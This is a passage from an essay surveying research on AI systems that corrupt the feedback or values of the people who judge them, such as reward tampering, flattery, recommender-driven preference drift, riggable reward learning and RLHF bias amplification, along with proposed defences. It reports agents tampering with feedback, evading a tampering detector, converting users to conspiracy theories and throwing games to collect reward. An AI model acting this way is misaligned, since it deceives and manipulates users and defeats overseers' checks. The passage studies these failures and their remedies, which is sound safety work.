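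If nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do reliably well. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects 8 points of true reward over ten steps in one, it collects 2 in the other. A court that sees only the residents' approval has the same difficulty, because a good plant with reliable residents and a bad plant with corrupted ones can receive the same approval.

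Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't help enough. Suppose there are ten states and at most two are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can still lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step in the long run, even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, the robot never gets a working reading of the shower. Asking Bob after his conversion whether it was good has the same flaw.

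### Reports from somewhere else

The robot could do better by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback, meaning that an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. Let q be the largest number of states in which the agent's information may be corrupt. They prove that an agent able to travel between any two states can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

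- the agent can observe the state's reward from somewhere known to be free of corruption;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

With more than 2q reports, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q are wrong and all the correct ones agree. Under the same conditions, average regret per step falls to zero for an agent that maximises expected true reward.

For example, three towns, A, B and C, use the same AI system and act as reporters. Each judges whether the AI has been good (1) or bad (0) for each town. It has in fact been good for A and bad for B and C, but it has corrupted the residents of C, which makes C a corrupt reporter.

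| Who is judging | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents of B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents of C (corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each town judged only itself, the verdicts would be 1, 0 and 1. Someone who knew that at most one town was corrupted would still face four possibilities, since all three verdicts could be right or any one could be wrong. With all nine verdicts, only the true answer fits. Here q is 1 and each town has three judges, which is more than 2q. Two judges would have been enough only if they agreed. If the AI had corrupted B in the same way as C, the majority would have been wrong about both A and C, and the residents of A would have looked like the corrupted ones.

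The proof assumes that all uncorrupted judges agree. Working thermometers do, but a fishing town and a factory town could disagree about a river even if no AI had influenced either of them. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits sensor errors and that human misjudgements probably need a different analysis. They still think combining sources may help with other kinds of corruption, and note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

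When outside reports aren't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all the options that look good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. If good options are plentiful and the agent can stay wherever it likes, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

where |S| is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. The river town could similarly be wary of whatever its residents now love most. That would protect it from an AI that had given them a few strange enthusiasms, but not from one that had changed most of what they like.

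### Asking about an action the AI did not take

Developers can use the same idea while they train a system. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In ordinary training, the user rates an action after the assistant has taken it, so an action that changes the user also changes its rating.

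In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose a user would rate an honest reply at 5 and flattery at 2, but being flattered makes them add 10 to any rating.

| Action taken | Rating if asked about honesty | Rating if asked about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 5 | 2 |
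| Flattery | 15 | 12 |

Ordinary training compares 5 with 12 and teaches the assistant to flatter. With decoupled approval, honesty is 3 points ahead whichever action the assistant took. In symbols, the agent updates its parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

where k is the action it asked about, d is the rating, π_θ is its policy and α sets the size of the step. The gradient term averages to zero, so a bonus that doesn't depend on k has no effect on the average update.

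Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored in blocks. The agent can change its own score by moving the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 points of true reward. Two versions of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and earned 13.7 and 11.9. An agent trained on rewards it couldn't alter earned 14.8 and also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Decoupling accounted for only part of the improvement, since agents trained on approval without it tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes.

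The researchers also tried penalising an agent whenever a detector caught it tampering. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. This is a reason to prefer judges an AI cannot influence over judges who try to notice when it is influencing them.

However, the proofs assume that the user's ratings would be accurate without tampering, and that tampering shifts every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. Influence on values often works this way. Once an AI has shown Bob conspiracy theories, he rates showing them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If it hasn't, he rates showing them at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Suppose the AI shows them a fraction p of the time and is trained with decoupled approval. Showing them then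 gets an average rating of 200p − 100 and doing nothing gets 10 − 110p, so showing them scores higher if p is above about 0.35. An AI that rarely showed Bob conspiracy theories at first would learn to stop, but one that already showed them half the time would learn to always do it.

This is still better than ordinary training, which would compare 100 with 10 and convert Bob regardless of what the AI did at first. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantees could still hold if such actions are rare enough, and Bob's case meets that condition. But once most of a town has changed, asking its residents about actions the AI didn't take won't get an independent answer.

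### Neighbours, foreigners and other machines

People who have hardly used the AI are the closest thing to observers known to be uncorrupted. A court could form a panel from them, much as it excludes jurors who have a stake in a case. But some may have avoided the AI because they distrust anything new, and they may condemn changes that did no harm. They also know the least about living with the system, and someone who has never had an AI trainer may see what it did for Diana as only nagging. Those who live in the town have some claim to a say because they will share the burdens of a correction, but that doesn't entitle a few hundred abstainers to decide for everyone else.

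People from other cultures may be more independent still, if their news and assistants come from different companies. They may know a lot about polluted rivers but little about what this one meant to the town. They also disagree with the residents for reasons that predate AI. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A foreign panel that rejected the town's views on the river might also reject its views on child-rearing, and the AI would not have caused that second disagreement.

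Foreigners have the least right to tell the town what to do, but their opinions can be useful evidence. Suppose that fishing villages, big cities and religious communities, which agree on little else, all regard a dead river as a loss. If only the people who used the AI disagree, the town has a reason to suspect its own judgment. The disagreement doesn't prove the town wrong, because it may have learned something the others haven't.

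An AI system from another developer could compare thousands of towns and read every council record, which no human panel could do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on training AI systems to disclose what they know, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) propose a related check within a single system. They would use different methods and data to train various components to report on what the system predicts. They would treat an action as a problem if any reporter indicated tampering, because a majority vote would miss a danger that only one had found. They warn that this rule stops working if developers train any reporter to raise alarms.

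Their rule suits questions such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, where a single reporter may have found the truth. Applied to changes in values, it would flag anything that any reporter had learned to rate badly. It is also unclear what would make a machine competent to judge values, since it learns about them from people's writing and ratings. An AI auditor also has no authority over the town unless someone with authority has granted it.

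### Why outsiders become scarce

The condition about 2q judges gets harder to meet as more people use the same AI. Suppose a region has 25 towns and each judges all 25. In the model, a majority vote is sure to be right as long as the AI has corrupted no more than 12 towns. Once it has corrupted 13 in the same way, the vote is wrong, and the other 12 look like the ones with a problem. The people who avoid the AI also become less typical as their numbers shrink, which makes them easier to dismiss as cranks.

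Using several AI auditors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the town hires nine, and each has a 20% chance of having learned the same mistaken standard. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 2%. If all nine learned from the same data and go wrong together, that chance is 20%, which is no better than hiring one. When developers train auditors on much the same web text, or on the output of each other's models, the chance is probably closer to 20% than the number of auditors suggests. The training data may also include text by people an earlier AI has influenced. For example, an auditor trained on ten years of the town's newspapers could learn that residents don't mind dead fish.

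### The people we would be if we knew more

If no suitable judge exists, one could try to work out what such a judge would decide. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as a goal for a superintelligent AI. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this would not be helping Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's *volition* is for box B.

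*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and adds further conditions:

- We would be more the people we wished we were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.
- We would have grown up further together, because people develop their values in company and not alone in a padded cell.
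- The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes converge and don't conflict with each other.
- The AI would extrapolate and interpret our wishes in the way we would want it to.

A strong and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement here is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also tentatively suggests that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing about one specific outcome. Under that rule, stopping the AI from changing the river town further would be easier to justify than giving its residents a particular set of values.

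CEV isn't fully independent of what the AI has done, because the extrapolation starts from knowledge of actual people, which might include a complete reading of their brains and would include any changes the AI has made to them. Knowing more would correct residents who wrongly think the waste is harmless. For residents who know what it does and don't mind, the result depends on whether they still wish they were people who cared. Starting from records of their earlier values would avoid the change, but the gaps in those records would affect the result. Because CEV covers all of humankind, the altered wishes of one town would have little effect, but this advantage would disappear if the AI had billions of users.

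Nobody knows how to compute CEV, so its competence is hypothetical. Yudkowsky imagined an advanced AI computing it, so people would have to trust a machine's account of what they would want. He also warns against humans claiming to follow each other's extrapolated volition. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. A court that overruled the town based on its residents' extrapolated wishes would be in much the same position as the politician.

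Carroll and colleagues treat CEV as an example of a *privileged-reward objective*, which tells an AI to choose the policy that maximises

E[ Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where θ* is the cognitive state whose standard the designer considers correct. This handles both of their contrasting cases. A designer can choose natural Bob and energised Diana, and the AI will then leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch. But it works only because the designer has already decided who is right. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to the formula if the chosen standard leads to good behaviour, but think it is hard to find one that does in complex settings. Even a good choice of θ* doesn't keep people near it, since an AI that serves Derek's ambition to be a poet still ends up destroying that ambition.

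### Handing the decision to protected selves

Christiano and colleagues also rely on people who have had longer to think, but connect them more clearly to people today. You delegate the decision to a later version of yourself, living in conditions you trust, who can delegate it to a still later one. Someone along this chain eventually judges the outcome. In their proposal, the people who judge a possible future are separate from the people who live in it, so an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. The judges can learn about that future by asking today's AI what it predicts.

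Someone could still manipulate the judges. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful, and you can find no flaw in how you reached that view. But beforehand you would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, and if you had seen a different one, you would almost certainly have concluded that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. If you average the judgments of all these possible later selves, the one who loves paperclips has little effect on the result, even if you don't know how the manipulation worked or that it happened.

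In the river town, this would mean comparing all the ways of running the news feed that residents would have found equally acceptable before the launch. If they stopped caring about the river only under the feed the AI chose, their indifference is suspect. If they would have stopped caring under nearly all of these feeds, the method treats their new view as normal. That could be right if they came to value their jobs more. But if every feed that competes for attention makes people indifferent to rivers, the average is corrupted as well.

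Christiano and colleagues raise a related problem. Suppose that people can think clearly only in air of a certain composition, and that most other mixtures slowly drive them mad. If we average people's conclusions over all mixtures, the mad ones outweigh the sane ones, and the sane ones look like the result of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues propose a presumption in favour of conditions close to those that humans are adapted to. They reject a presumption in favour of whatever would happen by default, since the default may include other skilled manipulators.

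This proposal handles entitlement better than the others, because the judges act for people who chose them. The judges' independence depends on when the chain of delegation begins. Residents who delegate before the AI arrives will probably choose later selves who still care about the river, but those who delegate afterwards may not. The judges' competence depends on an AI honestly answering questions about worlds that never happened. Christiano and colleagues call the averaging idea their best current guess and expect many complications in making it precise.

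### A floor instead of a judge

Kazeev and Phan would settle some questions without using human preferences. They argue that people often reward an AI for something other than what they say they want, since users ask for honesty but reward flattery. They therefore propose a fixed minimum standard for all AI systems, with one objective and three constraints, each of which can be checked against something other than people's approval.

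| Part of the floor | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| Competence (the objective) | Results in the world, using measures chosen in advance |
| Factual accuracy | How well the AI's forecasts and stated probabilities turn out |
| Honesty | Whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities |
| Lawfulness | Whether it supports rules that apply predictably and impersonally |

Kazeev and Phan call this floor objective rather than moral. They defend it as a set of means almost any society needs, whatever its goals, and leave most disagreements about values to local communities. They criticise CEV because its final test is still what people would want. If idealised people approved of lying to patients for their own good, an AI following CEV would tell lies that the floor would forbid.

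An investigator could apply the floor without asking any resident of the river town how they feel. If the AI faked the water measurements or helped the plant bribe an inspector, it broke the rules. But suppose it told the truth and obeyed the law, and residents came to prefer jobs to fish. Kazeev and Phan give growth versus conservation as an example of a trade-off where no outside benchmark makes either side right. The floor therefore can't settle this case, which is the one that made a corrupted judge a problem.

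An AI could also influence how people apply the floor. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which results count as competent, so an AI that changes the goal also changes the test. Residents who wanted an assistant to help them restore the river may now want one that helps them expand the plant, and the assistant could pass the test both times. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor and let affected communities challenge it. This makes the floor more legitimate, but it also lets people whom the AI has influenced press for weaker rules. Kazeev and Phan accept that preferring external benchmarks is itself a choice rooted in a tradition, though they think the people who build AI systems have largely made that choice already.

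### Who chooses the judge

Suppose the river town's council agrees to let an outsider decide, and can invite fishermen from upstream, economists from the capital or an AI auditor. Councillors who no longer care about the river will probably dismiss the fishermen as sentimental and prefer the economists. So even if they choose in good faith, they could end up with a judge who shares their altered standard.

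The formal proposals also depend on a choice like this. The theorem about corrupted rewards requires a safe observer or a limit on q. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where all the reports are wrong in a consistent way without such assumptions. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but acknowledges that they choose where the extrapolation starts. Carroll and colleagues say that picking θ* requires a normative stance. The town could ask a higher court to appoint the judge, but someone would then have to decide whether the AI had altered that court too.

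The council may be able to choose a procedure without first agreeing on the right verdict. An AI that changed what residents think about rivers may not have changed their ideas about fairness. They might still accept a panel drawn by lot from towns that don't use the AI, or let supporters and opponents of the plant each strike names from a list of possible judges. Ideally they would have agreed on the procedure before the AI arrived, when nobody knew which side the procedure would favour.

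The panel could also give the residents reasons instead of orders. People from upstream might remind them of something they had stopped noticing, such as children swimming in the river in summer. If the residents listen carefully and still don't mind the loss, the panel's independence alone doesn't give it the right to overrule them.

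## Preventing the influence because correction comes too late

A panel from upstream can tell the river town's residents that they have lost something, but only after they have changed. A court that traces how each of them changed, or a historian who reads the old surveys, also arrives after the change. Some researchers would therefore act before the AI starts, while the people deciding still hold values it hasn't influenced. They would build the AI so that it doesn't influence people's values, or at least gains nothing by doing so.

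Carroll and colleagues say that an objective gives an AI an *incentive* to influence someone if every optimal policy under that objective influences them. Removing this incentive is a different aim from preventing the influence, because an AI without the incentive can still change people, much as a careless driver can hurt someone without meaning to.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

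An AI that learns its goals from people while it is already pursuing them may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. A child who is told to be a banker can earn 10 points, but one who is told to be a doctor can earn only 1. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning process:

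- In a *riggable* process, the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.
- In an *unriggable* process, that average is the same whatever the agent does.
- In an *uninfluenceable* process, the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter.

In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

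where R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and μ is a way the world could be. The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. Which kind the child faces depends on the parents.

| What the parents would answer | Kind of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
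| Each "banker" or "doctor" at random, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the riggable case, suppose the child loses a point by asking the mother. The child still asks her and earns 9 points as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse by both standards, since a banker would rather have 10 points than 9 and a doctor would rather have 1 than 0.

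A riggable agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues put the agent, as the child, in a small grid world where both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and where a child who asks neither gives each career equal weight. The agent knew the answer would be "doctor", so it didn't ask. It went straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 points under equal weighting but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

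Being unriggable isn't enough either. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if it wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point by losing. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

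Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to pursue whatever goal a person will write down an hour from now can gain by writing the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it is told instead to pursue the goal the person *would have* written had nobody switched it on. This is the inaction baseline applied to the AI's instructions, and it is just as hard to estimate.

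It also protects the AI's goal rather than the person. The natural-shifts objective also uses a world without the AI as its standard, and it still leads the AI to push Derek into life as a poet, which he comes to hate.

Preventing the influence also makes it harder to correct an AI later. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the town would have to work out most of what it wanted in advance and give up some of its power to change its mind.

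### Removing the reward for acting through people

Designers could instead let the AI pursue an ordinary reward but give it no credit for what it gains by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. One example is a person's political beliefs.

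Their method starts from a diagram of causes. An AI has an incentive to control something if an arrow leads from its action to that thing and another leads on from there to its reward. A *path-specific objective* cuts the route that runs through the delicate part. If U is the total reward, a the action and Z the delicate part of the world, an ordinary agent chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z_a)]

where Z_a is how the delicate part develops after a. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises

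E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action ā. The action still has its real effects on everything else.

Suppose Bob's cognitive state is the delicate part and the default is to do nothing. The AI then scores every exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, as natural Bob would, even if the actual Bob has been converted by then and would score it at 100. The AI therefore has no reason to convert him.

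Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, but one with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path.

If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the second agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often consider this desirable, because the agent adapts to events it didn't aim for. But an agent with no incentive to control where the person is also has no incentive to pull them out. In the river town, such an AI would not try to make residents indifferent to fish. If they became indifferent anyway, it would take advantage of the change and do nothing to reverse it.

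The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but not when they use it as a mallet. They suspect that political beliefs are fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions.

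Their second experiment tested a case without stability. They simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. An ordinary recommender gradually encouraged predictable users to use the platform and to develop still more predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Farquhar and colleagues also imagine a user for whom the most interesting articles happen to be radicalising. A system that chooses articles only for how interesting they are would radicalise this user without gaining anything from the change.

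Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the simulation, they protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty to the platform, assuming it is fine to earn loyalty through good service. People who remember the protests over GPT-4o might want to protect users from some kinds of loyalty too.

### Penalties, constraints and short horizons

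To limit accidental influence as well, designers have to measure the change itself. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, which are ways for preferences to develop that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. They use two, staying at one's initial preferences and developing as one would with random recommendations. The recommender then maximises

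E[ Σ_t ( r_t(u_t) + ν_1 · r_t(u_0) + ν_2 · r_t(u_t^rnd) ) ]

where r_t(u) is how much a user with preferences u would value the content shown at step t. The preferences are those the user actually has (u_t), those they started with (u_0) and those they would have had with random recommendations (u_t^rnd). The weights ν_1 and ν_2 set how much the last two count. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight, with these results for simulated users:

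| Recommender | By the preferences users developed | By their initial preferences | By the preferences random recommendations would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender with the penalty had the highest total, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty as a hedge. They don't know what value to put on a change of preferences, but they think it should not be zero, the value used in current systems. They accept that the penalty will sometimes count against a harmless recommender, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

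If an AI could make people fanatical enough, the gain would always outweigh the penalty. With equal weights, the same formula stops the AI from converting Bob. Once he is a convert, each further exposure to conspiracy theories scores 100 by his present standard and −100 by each of the other two, for a total of −100. Leaving natural Bob alone scores 10 by all three, for a total of 30. But if converted Bob scored each exposure at 300, the total would be 100, and over six steps or more, converting him would score higher than leaving him alone.

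The *constrained real-time objective* proposed by Carroll and colleagues removes that possibility. The AI maximises what people want at each moment, but only among policies that satisfy

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

so the person's cognitive states must develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. No score, however high, buys an exception. The result for Bob is that the AI does nothing. The same happens in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, including Diana's.

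A *myopic* objective doesn't constrain how people develop, but shortens the AI's horizon to a single step. The AI then cannot sacrifice reward now to make a person easier to please later, and it never discovers strategies that take many steps. It doesn't show conspiracy theories to natural Bob, since he would dislike the first exposure, but it keeps feeding them to a Bob who already believes them. Short horizons also encourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues say this is partly why YouTube explored longer ones. Myopic systems are also less capable, and it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

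### What every possible self would accept

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows influence as long as no version of the person objects. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π by the standard of someone in cognitive state θ. Everyone the person could become must like the policy at least as much as having the AI do nothing. Several policies may pass, so the *ParetoUD* objective selects one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is better by some standard and at least as good by all the rest.

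The objective does permit some actions. For example, the AI could warn Bob that his house is on fire, because natural Bob and converted Bob would presumably both want it to.

On conspiracy theories they never agree. Suppose the AI shows them on k of H steps and does nothing on the others. Natural Bob's score is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

If the AI does nothing throughout, Bob scores it at 10H. A single exposure therefore lowers his score by 110 points, and the policy fails the test. Exposing Bob at random doesn't help, because any chance of an exposure lowers his expected score. So ParetoUD permits only doing nothing. It also leaves Diana on the couch, because tired Diana has the same scores as Bob and the same veto.

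This method of settling a dispute between two selves favors natural Bob because of its baseline, although it looks neutral. Suppose a recommender has shown Bob conspiracy theories for years, and the town treats continuing to show them as the default. Converted Bob then loses 200 points relative to the default for each step without them, so he can veto any change, and the only permitted policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever.

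The number of vetoes also grows with the AI's power, because Θ contains every state the AI could bring about. If the AI could turn Bob into someone who would rather burn than take advice from a machine, that possible Bob could veto the fire warning.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective will often permit nothing, and suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That may be good advice for a companion chatbot, but a school would find the standard hard to meet.

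### A budget for influence

A less strict approach is to allow some influence and cap the amount. Under the *bounded influence* rule that Kanwal and Tran proposed in January 2026, designers choose a baseline policy π_0 and measure how far the AI's policy π moves a person away from it:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

Here d is a distance between the person's expected preferences at step t under the two policies. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a limit δ_max at every step and keep the sum of Δ(t) over all steps at or below a budget B.

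In the earlier example, the resident's support for the chemical plant starts at 4 and rises by 0.4 a step with the AI, compared with 0.1 without it. The gap is 0.3 after one step and 3 after ten, and the gaps over those ten steps sum to 16.5. If the AI then stops influencing the resident but the gap stays at 3, every further step adds another 3 to the sum. Unlike a stepwise baseline, this budget continues to include old influence, so an AI close to its limit has a reason to undo what it did.

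The rule as written has two problems. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the total gap at step t, not the latest addition to it, so an AI could move someone almost all the way to the limit in one step. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an even chance of moving the resident up or down by 3 points would show no divergence. Designers could fix both problems by limiting the change in Δ from step to step and by comparing whole distributions.

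Choosing π_0, δ_max and B is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they don't specify the numbers. They concede that comparing an AI against a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences involve serious harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

### When a model shapes its own training data

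All these methods assume that designers can give the system the intended objective. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a way this could fail even if nobody influences the people who rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers the model has written and record which is better but not why. If the model's good answers also contain propaganda and its poor ones don't, raters who choose the better answers will also be choosing the propaganda.

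To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small language model to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with a good answer that mentioned AI about half the time. The rest of the time, it gave a poor answer that didn't mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, and the reverse was true in 0.12%. Human raters gave similar results, with 36% and 1.3%.

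When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. Yet after further training on its rankings, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. In a simpler procedure, the researchers generated several answers and kept the one that a reward model trained on the rankings scored highest. The share rose from 20% with one answer to 60% with sixteen. The same procedure amplified nine other biases, including sexism, praise for Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

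An independent judge didn't prevent the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models built by other teams, all of which scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting answers with these models still amplified the bias, because the biased answers were better. When the researchers made both kinds of answer equally good, the amplification disappeared.

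The existing remedies that reduced the bias also held back improvements in answer quality. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. Two of three specialised reward models slowed the growth of the bias but lost much of the gain in quality, and with the third, the bias reached 100%. The researchers' own detector had a false positive rate of 56%.

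Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether it would arise in ordinary training. The experiment also didn't change anyone's values, but it matters for prevention because developers could collect honest ratings from people whom no AI has influenced and still release a system that spreads propaganda to millions of users.

### What a developer's rules can cover

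Developers also set rules for their models directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* states that humanity should control how AI is used and its behaviour shaped. In it, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for manipulation, for "undermining human autonomy" or for eroding participation in civic life.

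This commitment best fits deliberate abuse, such as a political campaign that uses a model to manipulate voters. It is harder to apply to the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, where users' tastes changed although nobody was using the system to change them. Respecting users' freedom can also require influencing them. If Diana asks a model to act as a trainer who won't take no for an answer, refusing to push her would override her choice, even though pushing her means overriding what she will want when she is tired.

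### Teaching, therapy and the cost of holding back

People often want an AI system to influence them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a client's starting values could encourage the unhealthy thinking that the client came to change, and a literature tutor that changed no pupil's tastes would be a poor teacher.

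Even telling people the truth can change what they want. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken theories, and that correcting the mistakes changed the preferences. A strict ban on influencing preferences would forbid such corrections. Kanwal and Tran's own framework could run into this conflict, because it encourages systems to reduce factual errors where the evidence is good but also limits how far people's preferences may move.

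Holding back can also do harm. If someone with a gambling addiction asks an assistant for help, one that avoids affecting their desires may leave them worse off. Its restraint also doesn't protect them from the casino's advertising.

Defenders of prevention can answer most of this by choosing a better baseline. If the AI is compared with a good human tutor, it uses none of its budget when it influences pupils as that tutor would. But deciding which tutors are good requires judging which changes in pupils are improvements, and prevention was supposed to spare people from making that judgment about one another after the fact.

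The judgment may at least be easier to make in advance, because a town that sets its limits before the AI arrives doesn't have to ask whether that AI has corrupted the people setting them. Earlier systems may already have influenced those people, though, and the company that builds the AI may profit from influence. Carroll and colleagues count this commercial incentive as a further reason for concern.

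Limits that suited the town when the plant opened may also be wrong twenty years later, when the children they were meant to protect are running the council. If the council can't revise the limits, the town has locked in the values of the people who wrote them. If it can, an AI that would gain from looser limits has a reason to influence the council.

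## Whether people can correct an influence on their own values

If prevention fails, the river town's residents will have to correct the AI's influence using the values it has left them with. There is a simple argument that they can't:

1. To correct an influence on their values, people have to judge whether it changed them for the worse.
2. Judging this requires a standard.
3. The only standard they have is the one that the influence altered.
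4. That standard would approve of the alteration whether it was good or bad.
5. So when people approve of how they have changed, their approval is no evidence that the change was good.

The fifth step is only the weak conclusion that approval alone proves nothing. To reach the much stronger conclusion that the residents cannot correct the influence themselves, one has to assume that it altered every value they could use to judge it and that they have only their own approval to go on.

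### Acceptance produced by power

The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar idea to judge governments. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains that Williams thought a legitimate state must offer its subjects a justification of its power that makes sense to them, given their society's values. A state could meet this demand by indoctrinating everyone, so Williams added the *critical theory principle*, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. If citizens accept their rulers only because state schools and state media taught them to, the justification is circular.

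By the same reasoning, the residents' approval of the AI doesn't count in its favour if the AI produced that approval. The principle may apply to a chatbot even if it seems not to coerce anyone. Aytac notes that Williams counted indoctrination as coercive power, and that in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he seems to apply the principle to any power that justifies itself.

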